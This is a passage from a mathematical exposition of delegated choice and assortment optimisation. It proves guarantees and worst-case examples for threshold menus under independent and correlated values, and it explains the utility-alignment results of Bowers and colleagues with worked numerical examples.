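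Khodabakhsh and colleagues choose the cutoff that balances these risks, t = u − D/2. The first term, u − t, is then exactly D/2. To bound D_t, consider the picks that the cutoff excludes. Each has a bias greater than u − D/2, so it contributes a bias difference of less than D/2. On average these picks can account for at most D/2 of D, and the picks that remain must account for the rest. So D_t is also at least D/2, and

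f(A_{u − D/2}) ≥ D/2

In the firm's case, the cutoff is the old top price minus half the average saving. Purchases that cost more than this each save the firm less than half the average, so excluding them reduces the total saving by at most half. In the example, the average saving is 8, so the cutoff is 20 − 4 = 16. The proof guarantees the firm 4 from this budget, and the firm gets 10.75.

More generally, a cutoff of u − xD, with x between 0 and 1, would guarantee the smaller of xD and (1 − x)D. This minimum is largest when x is one half, so this argument cannot guarantee more than half of the bias difference.

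### Adding up to three

Putting the two cutoffs together gives

f(A*) = S + D ≤ f(A_u) + 2f(A_{u − D/2})

If every threshold menu gave less than a third of f(A*), the right-hand side would be less than f(A*), which is impossible. At least one of the two cutoffs must therefore give at least a third of f(A*).

The principal only has to try each action's bias as a cutoff and keep the best resulting menu. It doesn't need to know u or D, which depend on an optimal menu it may be unable to compute. This search covers the menus produced by both cutoffs in the proof, and it may find a better one.

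The proof also gives a stronger bound when one part of the optimal utility is much larger than the other. Some threshold menu secures at least the larger of the surplus S and half the bias difference, D/2. The principal can therefore get at least 80% of the optimum if the surplus makes up 80% of the optimal utility, and at least 45% if it makes up only 10%. The bound falls to one third only when the bias difference is twice the surplus.

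### When the agent has a fixed outside option

Suppose the agent can always take an outside option, action 0, with a fixed nonnegative value v_0 and a bias b_0. We now let u be the larger of the highest bias in the optimal menu and the agent's utility from the outside option, v_0 + b_0. The agent still gets at least u from the optimal menu, and every action it might take still has a bias of at most u, so the argument for the surplus applies unchanged.

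For the lower cutoff, we treat the outside option as a wanted action that is available whatever the cutoff. The outside option may have a bias above t, but it gives the agent at most u. If the agent gets at least u from the unwanted action k, it would therefore take the outside option only if it was indifferent between the two. The agent breaks ties in the principal's favour, so the outside option must then be worth at least as much to the principal as k, which is worth at least u − t. The bound still holds, and the principal still gets a third. If the outside option's value is random, this reasoning fails, and threshold menus can do far worse.

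One example is a shop whose customer can leave without buying, provided that leaving always gives the customer the same utility and the customer's tastes for different goods are independent. The guarantee for this shop is better than one third. When the problem of choosing which goods to stock is translated into delegation, the outside option gives both sides nothing and every good has a negative bias, so u is zero. The surplus is the customer's utility multiplied by a negligible number, so almost all of the optimal utility is bias difference, which here is the shop's revenue.

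If the best assortment earns R on average, the shop can earn at least R/2 with a threshold menu that stocks every good priced at R/2 or more. This is because either the customer always finds one of these goods worth buying, or the goods outside the best assortment don't interfere with sales of those in it.

### Why the guarantee cannot be better than a third

Khodabakhsh and colleagues also give an example with five actions in which every threshold menu gives the principal barely more than a third of the optimum. The example uses a small number ε and a much smaller number δ, which only determines which action the agent prefers when several are almost equally good for it.

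| Action | Bias | Value to the principal | Agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 + 2δ with probability ε, otherwise 0 | 1 + 2δ or 0 |
| 2 | 1 − ε − δ | ε + 4δ | 1 + 3δ |
| 3 | 1 − ε | ε + δ | 1 + δ |
| 4 | 1 − δ | 5δ | 1 + 4δ |
| 5 | 1 | 1 with probability ε, otherwise 0 | 2 or 1 |

The best menu is {1, 3, 5}. The agent takes action 5 when it is good, because this gives the agent 2. If action 5 is bad and action 1 is good, the agent takes action 1, which gives it slightly more than action 3. If both are bad, the agent takes action 3. Leaving out the terms in δ, the principal gets

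ε + (1 − ε)ε + (1 − ε)²ε = 1 − (1 − ε)³

which is slightly less than 3ε. No other menu can give noticeably more, because the agent takes an action that is as good for the principal as any, up to a few multiples of δ, whatever the values turn out to be. The optimal menu here practically reaches the first-best, so the whole loss comes from using a threshold.

There are five cutoffs to try.

| Cutoff | Menu | What the agent takes | Principal's utility, leaving out δ |
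|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {1} | Action 1 | ε |
| 1 − ε − δ | {1, 2} | Always action 2 | ε |
| 1 − ε | {1, 2, 3} | Always action 2 | ε |
| 1 − δ | {1, 2, 3, 4} | Always action 4 | 0 |
| 1 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | Action 5 when it is good, otherwise action 4 | ε |

With the lowest cutoff, the principal benefits from action 1 when it is good but has no fallback when it isn't. Raising the cutoff to include action 2 provides a fallback worth ε, but the agent prefers action 2 even to a good action 1, so the principal no longer benefits from action 1. Adding action 3 makes no difference, because the agent likes it less than action 2. Adding action 4 leaves the principal with almost nothing, because the agent then always takes that action. With every action allowed, the agent takes action 5 when it is good and action 4 otherwise.

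Ignoring δ again, the optimal menu gives 3 − 3ε + ε² times the utility of the best threshold menu. This ratio is 2.71 when ε is 0.1 and 2.97 when ε is 0.01, and it approaches 3 as ε shrinks. Threshold menus therefore cannot guarantee more than a third of the optimal menu's utility for all independent values.

The optimal menu gets about ε of utility from each of three sources: a good action 5, a good action 1, and the fallback of action 3. Actions 2 and 4 prevent any threshold menu from combining these sources. Without action 2, the menu {1, 3} would be a threshold menu worth about 2ε. Without action 4, allowing every action would also give about 2ε, because the agent would fall back on action 2 when action 5 was bad. The optimal utility also splits in the worst proportion for the proof, with a surplus of about ε, almost entirely from action 5, and a bias difference of about 2ε from actions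 1 and 3.

The example depends on near-ties in the agent's preferences. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the best threshold menu gives the principal 0.1045, which is 38% of the optimal menu's 0.272. Raising the value of a good action 1 by 0.3%, from 1.002 to 1.005, makes the agent prefer it to actions 2 and 4. The optimal menu is then {1, 2, 5}, which gives the principal about 0.275. The best threshold menu now allows every action and gives about 0.195, or 71% of the optimum.

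## Outside options and correlated values: where threshold menus fall short

The one-third guarantee holds only if the values are independent and any outside option has a fixed value. Neither assumption is safe in practice, since a shop seldom knows what its customers could get elsewhere, and if one machine runs badly in a damp factory, the others probably do too. If either assumption fails, the best threshold menu can give the principal an arbitrarily small share of what the optimal menu gives.

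### A random outside option

Khodabakhsh and colleagues show this with an example that also works for a shop with fixed prices. In a small version, the shop can stock five goods, three that belong to the best assortment ("wanted") and two that don't ("unwanted"). The number in each good's name is its price, and its net benefit is its value to the customer minus that price.

| Good | Customer's net benefit | Chance of a sale when it is the customer's favourite in the shop | Average revenue in that case |
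|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted 9 | 1 with probability 1/3, otherwise −1 | 1/9 | 1 |
| Wanted 3 | 2 with probability 1/3, otherwise −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Wanted 1 | 3 with probability 1/3, otherwise −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unwanted 3 | 1.1 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| Unwanted 1 | 2.1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The chances of a sale depend on the customer's net benefit from buying elsewhere, which is 0.5 with probability 1/9, 1.5 with probability 2/9 and 2.5 with probability 2/3. The last two columns assume the higher benefit for the wanted goods. The customer never buys a good with a net benefit of −1.

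If the shop stocks the three wanted goods, it earns 1 on average whenever at least one of them suits the customer. This has probability 1 − (2/3)³, so the shop earns about 0.70 on average. That is the most any assortment can earn, and no threshold menu earns as much.

| Lowest price stocked | Goods | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Wanted 9 | 0.33 |
| 3 | Wanted 9, Wanted 3, Unwanted 3 | 0.56 |
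| 1 | All five | 0.56 |

With all five goods in stock, the customer buys Wanted 1 a third of the time. Otherwise the customer likes Unwanted 1 best, even when Wanted 3 would have been suitable. Unwanted 1 sells as often as a suitable Wanted 3, but at a third of the price.

The loss is small with three wanted goods but grows with their number. The general version has n wanted goods, priced at 1, n, n² and so on up to n^(n−1), and an unwanted good at every price except the highest. The best assortment earns 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, while the best threshold menu earns 2/n − 1/n². These are 0.65 and 0.19 when n = 10, and 0.63 and 0.02 when n = 100.

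The shop was guaranteed half of the best revenue when the outside option was fixed. If the outside option is random, the customer may pass over a wanted good for an unwanted one, then buy from another shop instead.

### The loss is never more than a factor of n

A short argument limits the damage. Let C_i be the part of the optimal utility that comes from action i:

C_i = E[v_i · 1{the agent takes i from A*}]

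Now use b_i as the cutoff. Whenever the agent would have taken i from the optimal menu A*, it can still do so, and anything it takes instead must give it at least as much utility. The new pick can't have a higher bias than i, so it must be worth at least v_i to the principal. (The agent won't switch to the outside option, because it could have taken that before and preferred i.) Therefore

f(A_{b_i}) ≥ C_i

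If the optimal menu has n actions and the outside option is worth nothing to the principal, the optimal utility is the sum of n such contributions. At least one of them is no smaller than 1/n of the total, and the corresponding cutoff secures it. If the outside option is worth something to the principal, there is one more contribution, so the guarantee becomes 1/(n + 1). The shop example shows that any guarantee depending only on n can be better by at most a constant factor.

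### Large losses need extreme values

The example uses an unrealistically wide range of prices. With n = 10, the most expensive good costs a billion times as much as the cheapest. The best threshold menu's revenue falls to a tenth of the best revenue only at n = 31, where the top price is more than 10^44 times the lowest.

Khodabakhsh and colleagues prove that something of this sort is unavoidable when values are independent. Let ρ be the largest value that any action can have, divided by the optimal utility f(A*). The best threshold menu then loses at most a factor of order

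log ρ / log log ρ

The proof is easiest to follow for a shop. Suppose every threshold menu earns at most R/(16α), where R is the best revenue and α is a whole number of at least 4. Then no single good can contribute much of R, because a menu with its cutoff at that good's price would earn at least as much as the good contributes. We can therefore sort the goods in the best assortment from most to least expensive and cut the list into α groups that contribute roughly equal amounts.

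Let q_j be the lowest price in group j, and let p_j be the probability that the customer's favourite good in the best assortment belongs to group j. Consider stocking everything priced at q_j or more. As in the one-third proof, independence lets us replace all the unwanted goods with a single good k that has a fixed appeal to the customer. Let s be the probability that the customer prefers k to shopping elsewhere.

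Good k affects revenue in two ways.

- It can draw customers away from group j. The shop loses a sale this way only if the customer's favourite was in group j and beat shopping elsewhere, in which case k beats shopping elsewhere too. Goods in group j cost at most q_{j−1}, so the expected loss is at most p_j · s · q_{j−1}.
- It can also keep customers in the shop. If the customer's favourite belongs to another group but k beats shopping elsewhere, the shop sells something for at least q_j. This is worth at least (1 − p_j) · s · q_j.

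By assumption, the cutoff earns less than group j contributes to R, so the loss must be larger than the gain. The probability s appears in both and cancels, which leaves

q_{j−1} / q_j > (1 − p_j) / p_j

If the α groups are equally likely, each p_j is 1/α and the right-hand side is α − 1, so each group's price must be more than α − 1 times that of the next cheaper group. Even if the groups aren't equally likely, their probabilities add up to at most 1, so the product of the ratios (1 − p_j)/p_j over the first α − 1 groups is at least (α − 2)^(α−1) by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means.

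The cheapest group also has to supply its share of R, which stops its prices from being negligible. Putting these facts together gives

ρ ≥ (α − 2)^(α−1) / (8α)

The right-hand side grows faster than any exponential in α. Solving for α shows that it is at most of order log ρ / log log ρ. The same proof works for delegation in general if we replace the price of a good with u − b_i, the minimum value action i must have for the agent to take it. A cutoff at u handles the surplus, as before.

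So threshold menus do very badly only if the optimal menu draws similar shares of its utility from actions whose values differ enormously, and the most valuable actions yield utility extremely rarely. A shop whose goods cost between 10 and 100 and which sells something to most visitors is far from this case. But the theorem's constants are too loose to give such a shop a useful guarantee. For ρ = 1,000, the proof guarantees only 1/128 of the optimum.

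A random outside option needn't do any harm at all. The multinomial logit model, under which threshold menus are optimal, has one.

### Correlated values

If values are correlated, an unwanted action can be attractive to the agent in exactly the states where it does harm, and the one-third guarantee fails even without an outside option. The following example, a small case of one by Khodabakhsh and colleagues, has three states of the world.

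| Action | Bias | Value in state 1 (probability 1/7) | Value in state 2 (probability 2/7) | Value in state 3 (probability 4/7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

From the menu {1, 3, 5}, the agent takes action 1 in state 1, action 3 in state 2 and action 5 in state 3. Each is the principal's best action in that state, and the principal gets 24/7, or about 3.43, on average. Each state contributes the same amount to this average, because each is twice as likely as the one before it and worth half as much.

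The best threshold menu allows every action and gives the principal about 2.13. In states 1 and 2, the agent gets 8 from the right action but 8.2 from action 4, so it takes action 4. A threshold menu that forbids action 4 must also forbid action 5, the only action worth anything in state 3.

With k states built in the same way, the optimal menu gives slightly more than k, while the best threshold menu gives little more than 2. The loss is a factor of about k/2 and already exceeds 3 when k is 6. The least likely state has probability p_min = 1/(2^k − 1), so k is close to log₂(1/p_min).

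### Halving the states

The loss can't be much worse than that. Khodabakhsh and colleagues prove that some threshold menu always comes within a factor of order log(1/p_min) of the optimum, no matter how the values are correlated. Their proof repeatedly halves the set of states, and it is simpler if we make the halves exact.

We sort the states by the bias of the action that the agent takes from the optimal menu, highest first, and divide them into slices. The first slice contains the top half of the probability, the second the next quarter, the third the next eighth, and so on. If a state falls across a boundary, we treat it as two identical states. The states after slice r then have a total probability of 2^(−r), the same as slice r.

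Let t_0 be the highest bias in the optimal menu and t_r the lowest bias that the agent takes in slice r. Let V_r be what slice r contributes to the optimal utility.

First set the cutoff at t_{r−1}. In slice r, the agent's old pick is still available, so the agent does at least as well as before. The old pick had a bias of at least t_r and the new one has a bias of at most t_{r−1}, so the principal loses at most the difference. Hence

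V_r ≤ f(A_{t_{r−1}}) + 2^(−r) · (t_{r−1} − t_r)

Now lower the cutoff to t_r. In the states after slice r, the old pick is again still available, and it gives the agent at least t_0, because the agent could always have taken the action with the highest bias. The new pick has a bias of at most t_r, so it is worth at least t_0 − t_r to the principal, which is no less than t_{r−1} − t_r. Hence

f(A_{t_r}) ≥ 2^(−r) · (t_{r−1} − t_r)

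The loss in the first inequality is no larger than what the lower cutoff secures in the second, so

V_r ≤ f(A_{t_{r−1}}) + f(A_{t_r})

Each slice therefore contributes at most twice what the best threshold menu gives. Let m be log₂(1/p_min), rounded up. After m slices, the remaining probability is at most p_min, so all that is left is part of a single state. A cutoff at the bias of the agent's pick in that state secures its contribution. Adding everything up,

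f(A*) ≤ (2m + 1) · max_t f(A_t)

With 1,000 equally likely states, m is 10 and some threshold menu gives at least 1/21 of the optimum. With a million equally likely states, some threshold menu gives at least 1/41. In the example with k = 20, the least likely state has a probability of about one in a million and threshold menus lose a factor of about 10, so the bound has the right form but may overstate the loss several times over.

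The argument still works if the agent has an outside option, even a random one. At both cutoffs, we use only states in which the agent's old pick is still available, and the agent already preferred that pick to the outside option.

The bound is most useful when there are many actions but few states. If 30 actions each independently take one of two equally likely values, p_min is 2^(−30) and the bound is 61, which is worse than the factor of 30 from adding up contributions and far worse than 3. Because the bound depends only on the probability of the least likely state, a single state with a probability of one in a billion raises it to 61, even if what happens in that state hardly matters to anyone.

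Correlation does little harm for some kinds of bias. In their early manuscript, Khodabakhsh and colleagues consider an agent that bears costs the principal does not, such as a worker who puts in the effort for a project, so every bias is zero or negative. If every action is also worth its cost to the agent, meaning v_i + b_i is never negative, and there is no outside option, then some threshold menu gives at least half of the optimum.

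The value of the agent's pick from the optimal menu is the sum of the agent's utility and the cost the agent bears. If the principal allows every action, the agent gets at least as much utility as under the optimal menu, and the principal always gets at least as much as the agent. If the principal allows only the most costly action, that action is worth at least its cost, which is at least the cost of any other action. So one of these two menus gives the principal at least the larger of the two amounts in the sum.

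### What retail research adds

A separate theory covers shops with fixed prices, and it also allows for correlated tastes. Berbeglia and Joret (2016), in *Assortment optimisation under a general discrete choice model*, assume only that adding goods never makes a customer more likely to choose any particular good already on offer, or to leave without buying. Any customer who ranks the options and takes the best one meets this condition, however tastes are correlated.

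Let the different prices be r_1 < r_2 < ... < r_k, with r_0 = 0, and let N_i be the probability that a customer buys something priced at r_i or more from the best assortment. If the shop stocks every good priced at r_i or more, it makes a sale with probability at least N_i, because removing the cheaper goods from the best assortment can't reduce sales of the others, and adding goods can't reduce the overall chance of a sale. Each sale brings in at least r_i, so the best threshold menu earns at least r_i · N_i for every i.

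We can also write the best revenue R as a sum over price steps, in which a sale at r_3 counts as r_1 plus (r_2 − r_1) plus (r_3 − r_2):

R = Σ_i (r_i − r_{i−1}) · N_i

Since N_i is at most the best threshold revenue divided by r_i, R is at most that revenue multiplied by the sum of (r_i − r_{i−1})/r_i. This sum is at most k and also at most 1 + ln(r_k/r_1). So if the most expensive good costs ten times as much as the cheapest, the best threshold menu earns at least 30% of the best revenue.

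A shop can use this bound in reverse. If its best threshold menu earns 300 a day and its highest price is ten times its lowest, no assortment can earn more than about 990 a day. The shop can find this limit by trying the threshold menus, without modeling how its customers choose.

Berbeglia and Joret also prove that these bounds are tight. Their example has several types of customer, each interested only in products made for that type. Suppose 10% of a phone company's visitors are students, 1% are families and 0.1% are executives. The company can offer a student plan at 10, family plans at 10 and 100, and executive plans at 10, 100 and 1,000, and everyone buys the cheapest plan on offer for their type. If it offers only the most expensive plan for each type, each type brings in 1 on average across all visitors, for a total of 3. The best threshold menu offers all the plans and earns 1.11,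 or 37% as much, because everyone then pays 10. As the gaps between prices grow, this percentage falls towards one third.

The price bound doesn't carry over to delegation in general. A shop that stocks only goods priced at 100 or more earns at least 100 on every sale, but a firm that caps the price of a machine has no guaranteed minimum, since a cheap machine may turn out to be worthless. Khodabakhsh and colleagues regard their bound for correlated values as related to Berbeglia and Joret's, but coarser and applicable to more kinds of delegation.

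For shops, the bound based on ρ can be much better or much worse than the one based on prices. If every good costs the same, the price bound shows that a threshold menu is optimal, even when only one visitor in a million buys anything and ρ is therefore a million. Conversely, adding one very cheap good that nobody wants can make the ratio r_k/r_1 huge without changing ρ.

When customers' tastes can be correlated in any way and they can leave without buying, no fast algorithm can do much better than a threshold menu in the worst case. Aouad and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor of log(r_k/r_1) raised to any fixed power below 1. For correlated delegation without an outside option, the known hardness result rules out only some constant factor, so a fast algorithm might still improve on the logarithmic factor.

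When tastes are independent, the cutoff itself causes the failure, since a later algorithm by Bowers and colleagues finds a nearly optimal assortment even when the outside option is random. Before that algorithm, no known method guaranteed any constant fraction of the optimum for such shops.

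## Utility alignment: why the best menu pays the principal when the agent also does well

The algorithm that succeeds where threshold menus fail relies on a property that Bowers and colleagues call utility alignment. Roughly, this means that when the principal chooses the best configuration, it gets most of its utility from outcomes in which the agent also does well.

To make this exact, let u^A be the agent's utility from its pick under the optimal configuration, and u^P the principal's utility from the same pick. Choose any level U, and let q be the probability that the agent gets at most U. These outcomes are the agent's worst q-share. The problem is f(q)-utility aligned if, for every such U,

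E[u^P | u^A ≤ U] ≤ f(q) · E[u^P]

The left-hand side is the principal's average utility over the agent's worst q-share of outcomes. Multiplying both sides by q shows that these outcomes supply at most a share q · f(q) of the principal's total expected utility.

If f is always 2, for example, the agent's worst 10% of outcomes account for at most 20% of the principal's utility, and the other 90% account for at least 80%. A principal that ignored the agent's worst 0.5% of outcomes when comparing menus would therefore overlook at most 1% of the optimal menu's utility, which makes the property useful for designing algorithms.

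Every problem is aligned with f(q) = 1/q, because the principal's utility is never negative and so no set of outcomes can contribute more than the total. Alignment is therefore informative only when f(q) is smaller than 1/q. For example, f = 2 limits how much of the principal's utility can come from the agent's worst 10% of outcomes, but not how much can come from its worst half, which could contribute all of it.

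### Aligned outcomes and aligned preferences

Utility alignment describes the outcomes of the optimal menu, and it can hold even when the principal's and agent's preferences are far apart. Economists usually use "alignment" to describe the preferences themselves, which are given before anyone chooses a menu. The ally principle, for example, links the agent's discretion to how close its preferences are to the principal's.

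The earlier example, where action i has bias i, is an extreme case. With many actions, every menu gives the principal only a tiny share of the first-best, yet the optimal menu is perfectly aligned. Under that menu, the agent always takes the same action. Because that action's bias is fixed, the agent does badly exactly when the action is worthless to the principal.

An earlier version of the idea appears in the proof of the one-third guarantee, where Khodabakhsh and colleagues split the principal's utility from each pick into an aligned part, the surplus, and a misaligned part, the bias difference. Bowers and colleagues instead split the outcomes into those that are good for the agent and those that are bad.

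The two divisions can give very different impressions. In the example with the cheap and the expensive machine, the bias difference was 8 of the firm's 11, so most of the firm's utility counts as misaligned. But the firm makes this saving when the operator gets a machine of quality 24, and saves nothing when the operator gets only 22. Only 1 of the 11, or 9%, comes from the operator's worse half of outcomes.

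### Why delegated choice is 2-aligned

Bowers and colleagues prove that delegated choice with known biases and independent values is aligned with f = 2. They start from the optimal menu A* and remove its high-bias actions. The remaining actions give the principal at least half of its average utility in the agent's bad outcomes.

Choose a level U, and call an outcome bad if the agent gets at most U from A*. Let g* be the agent's pick from A*, and let X be the principal's average utility in the bad outcomes:

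X = E[v_{g*} | the agent gets at most U from A*]

We want to show that X ≤ 2f(A*). This is obvious if X is zero, so suppose X is positive. Let L contain the actions in A* whose bias is at most the cutoff U − X/2, and let H contain the others.

In a bad outcome, a pick from H can't be worth much to the principal. An action's value is the agent's utility minus the bias. The agent's utility is at most U and the bias is above U − X/2, so the value is less than X/2. Picks from H can therefore supply at most X/2 of the average X, and picks from L must supply the rest:

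E[v_{g*} · 1{g* is in L} | the agent gets at most U from A*] ≥ X/2

Suppose the principal offers only L. If the agent's favourite action in L gives the agent more than U, that action is worth more than X/2 to the principal, because its bias is at most U − X/2.

The other possibility is that every action in L gives the agent at most U. An outcome is bad under A* when every action in both L and H gives the agent at most U. Because the values in H are independent of those in L, the principal's average utility from L doesn't change if we look only at the bad outcomes of A*. In those outcomes, if the agent would have picked an action in L from A*, it picks the same action when offered only L. If it would have picked from H, it now picks an action worth at least zero to the principal. So the principal gets at least X/2 on average.

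In both cases L gives at least X/2 on average. Since A* is optimal, it does at least as well as L:

f(A*) ≥ f(L) ≥ X/2

This is the bound we wanted.

We can follow the steps in a variant of the first example. Action A still has bias 0 and is worth 10 or 0 with equal chance, and action B still has bias 4 and is always worth 5. Action C now has bias 7.5 and is worth 9 with probability 0.9 and 1 otherwise. The best menu is {A, B, C}. When C is worth 9, the agent takes it and gets 16.5. When C is worth 1, the agent takes A and gets 10 if A is worth 10, and otherwise takes B and gets 9.

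The agent's worst 10% of outcomes are those in which C is bad, so we can set U at 10. The principal gets 10 or 5 in these outcomes, so X is 7.5. The cutoff is 10 − 3.75 = 6.25, which removes C and leaves {A, B}. This smaller menu is guaranteed to give the principal at least 3.75, and it gives 7.5. The best menu gives 8.85, and 0.75 of that comes from the agent's worst 10% of outcomes, which is about 8%, compared with the 20% the theorem allows.

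The cutoff resembles the one at u − D/2 in the one-third proof, which also gave up at most half of an average. But a threshold menu also admits unwanted actions, and much of that proof was about controlling the harm they do. Here, L is part of the optimal menu, so it contains no unwanted actions. A principal that doesn't know the optimal menu can't construct L, but the proof needs only that L exists.

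### Why the constant cannot be lower than 2

An example with two actions shows that no constant below 2 would be correct. Let M be a large number. Action A has bias 0 and is worth M with probability 1/M and nothing otherwise. Action B has bias M − 1. It is worth 1 with probability 1/M, and otherwise it is worth 1 + 1/M. The two values are independent. With M = 10 and both actions on the menu, the outcomes are as follows.

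| Value of A | Value of B | Probability | Agent's pick | Agent's utility | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1% | A | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 9% | B | 10 | 1 |
| 10 or 0 | 1.1 | 90% | B | 10.1 | 1.1 |

In the top row, the agent is indifferent and takes A because the principal prefers it. Allowing both actions is optimal because it gives the principal 1.18 on average, compared with 1 for A alone and 1.09 for B alone.

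In the agent's worst 10% of outcomes, where B is worth 1, the principal gets 1.9 on average. This is 1.61 times its overall average. For general M the ratio is

(2 − 1/M) / (1 + 2/M − 2/M²)

which is 1.95 when M is 100 and approaches 2 as M grows.

Each action alone is worth about 1 to the principal on average. In the agent's worst outcomes, the principal gets A when A has its rare large value, M, and B otherwise. In all other outcomes, B is slightly more attractive to the agent, so the agent picks B even when A is worth M to the principal. As M grows, the agent's worst outcomes become rare and add almost nothing to the principal's overall average, which falls towards 1.

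The agent is hardly worse off in its worst outcomes, where its utility is 10 instead of 10.1. Utility alignment depends only on how the agent ranks outcomes, not on how much it prefers one to another.

### Badly chosen menus can be misaligned

The theorem applies only to optimal menus. Suppose action A has bias 0 and is always worth 100, while action B has bias 99.5 and is worth 1 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise. If the principal allows both, the agent takes B whenever B is worth 1, because B then gives it 100.5. In the remaining 1% of outcomes, the agent gets only 99.5 from B, so it takes A.

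The principal's expected utility is then 1.99, of which 1 comes from the 1% of outcomes that are worst for the agent. These outcomes supply just over 50% of the principal's utility, but under an optimal menu they could supply at most 2%. The principal's average utility in these outcomes is about 50 times its overall average. The obvious remedy is to forbid B, which raises the principal's utility to 100.

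This remedy works for any menu, because the proof uses the optimality of A* only at the end. Keeping only the actions with a bias of at most U − X/2 gives the principal at least X/2. If X is more than twice what the menu gives the principal now, removing the other actions therefore makes the principal better off. In the example, U and X are both 100, so the cutoff is 50 and the principal removes B.

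A principal can use this to test a menu, but a menu can pass without being good. For example, the menu {B} is well aligned because the agent does badly exactly when B is worthless, but it gives the principal only 0.99.

Even the optimal menu can be badly misaligned if values are correlated. In Khodabakhsh and colleagues' example with three states, each state supplies a third of the principal's utility under the best menu, although the least likely state has a probability of 1/7. The agent gets a utility of 8 from its choice in all three states. If we slightly lower the bias of action 1, the agent still makes the same choices, but the least likely state becomes the agent's worst. The agent's worst 14% of outcomes then supply 33% of the principal's utility, which is more than f = 2 allows.

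In the ten-state version, the least likely state has a probability of about 0.1% and supplies 10% of the principal's utility. The ratio is then 102 instead of 2, and it grows almost as fast as 2^k with the number of states k. No menu can fix this, because the principal already gets the first-best.

### Pricing and outside options

Bowers and colleagues also prove that pricing for a buyer who wants one item is 2-aligned, as long as the buyer's values for different items are independent. The proof for delegation carries over if the seller keeps only the more expensive items.

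Let X now be the average revenue in outcomes where the buyer gets at most U under the optimal prices. Items priced below X/2 supply less than X/2 of this, so the other items supply at least X/2. Suppose the seller withdraws the cheaper items and keeps the other prices the same. If the buyer's favourite remaining item gives it more than U, the buyer buys it, because U is at least the zero it gets by leaving. The seller then earns at least X/2. Otherwise, independence again implies that the seller earns at least X/2 on average. The optimal prices must do at least as well. The argument only withdraws items and changes no prices, so it also covers a shop whose prices are fixed.

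When the agent's outside option is random, alignment can fail if we count the utility the agent gets from that option. Suppose 99% of a shop's visitors can get something far better elsewhere. All of the shop's revenue then comes from the other 1%, who have the lowest utility, and no choice of goods can prevent this.

It holds again if we rank outcomes by what the customer gets from the best good in the shop. Suppose the value of the outside option is independent of the customer's tastes for the goods, and let G(x) be the probability that this value is at most x. When a good with price p is the customer's favourite in the shop and gives the customer x, it brings in p · G(x) on average. With X redefined in this way, the shop keeps the goods for which p · G(U) is at least X/2. The others contribute less than X/2 in the bad outcomes, because G(x) is no larger than G(U) there. If a remaining good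 gives the customer more than U, it is at least as likely to beat the outside option as a good that gives exactly U, so it brings in at least X/2.

The best assortment is therefore 2-aligned in this sense, even in the examples where threshold menus earn almost nothing. The same reasoning applies to delegation if the outside option is worthless to the principal.

### From single actions to whole menus

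These proofs depend on a tight link between the two parties' utilities. A low-bias action that gives the agent a lot must also be worth a lot to the principal, and an expensive good brings in its price whenever it sells. For problems without such a link, Bowers and colleagues have a weaker result that derives alignment for the whole problem from the alignment of each action.

Consider action i in its setting under the optimal configuration, and let q_i be the probability that it gives the agent at most U. The action is aligned by itself if, for every U,

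E[u_i^P | u_i^A ≤ U] ≤ f(q_i) · E[u_i^P]

If this holds for every action, and the principal can exclude any action it likes, then the whole problem is aligned with

max(4f(q), 4/√q)

This local-to-global lemma assumes, as before, that utilities are independent across actions and that the principal's are never negative. It also assumes that f(q) doesn't increase with q.

For the proof, let q again be the probability that the agent gets at most U from the optimal configuration, and let X be the principal's average utility in those outcomes. Each action contributes some part of X.

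Suppose a single action i supplies at least X/4. In a bad outcome, every action, including i, gives the agent at most U. Because the actions are independent, conditioning on the others doesn't change action i's average value to the principal, so that average is at least X/4 when action i gives the agent at most U. Since action i is aligned by itself, its overall average is at least X/(4f(q_i)), where q_i is the probability that it gives the agent at most U. The principal could get this average by offering only action i. The probability q that all the actions give the agent at most U is no greater than q_i, so f(q_i) is at most f(q). The optimal utility is therefore at least X/(4f(q)).

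Now suppose every action supplies less than X/4. We can split the menu into two groups that each supply at least X/4. We add actions to the first group until it reaches that amount. The last action added less than X/4, so the first group supplies less than X/2, which leaves more than X/2 for the second group.

The agent gets at most U exactly when neither group offers it more than U. These two events are independent, so their probabilities multiply to q, and at least one group has a probability of √q or more. The principal can keep that group and exclude the other. With probability at least √q, the agent then gets at most U, and in these outcomes the principal gets at least X/4 on average, by the same reasoning as for L. In the remaining outcomes, the principal gets at least zero. The optimal utility is therefore at least √q · X/4, so X is at most 4/√q times the optimal utility.

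If q is 1%, for instance, one of the groups leaves the agent at or below U at least 10% of the time. That group alone gives the principal at least a tenth of X/4, so X is at most 40 times the optimal utility.

The square root appears because we know nothing about what the principal gets when the remaining group gives the agent more than U, so the proof has to count it as zero. In delegated choice with known biases, a low-bias action is worth more than X/2 in those outcomes, so the bound there is much better. The table compares the largest share of the principal's utility that the agent's worst outcomes can supply under each bound, assuming f = 2 in the lemma.

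| Agent's worst outcomes | Known biases or pricing | Local-to-global lemma |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | No limit |
| 1% | 2% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 12.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 4% |

The lemma requires only a weak assumption. An action with a fixed bias is aligned by itself with f = 1, because its value to the principal rises and falls with the agent's utility. The same is true if the two utilities are unrelated, because the agent's dislike of the action is then no evidence about its value to the principal.

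Even direct conflict between the two parties may do little harm. Suppose an action divides 100 between them, and every division is equally likely. The principal gets 95 on average in the agent's worst 10% of outcomes, compared with 50 overall. Even for a smaller share of the agent's worst outcomes, the principal's average is never more than twice the overall average. An action violates the condition badly only if most of its value to the principal comes from rare outcomes that are also unusually bad for the agent. For example, an action might be worth 1,000 to the principal one time in a thousand, exactly when the agent suffers a loss, and nothing otherwise.

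The lemma therefore also covers agents with random biases, provided each action meets this condition. In the September 2026 seminar *Utility Configuration*, Pountourakis (2026) also discussed recent extensions to delegation problems with more than one choice.

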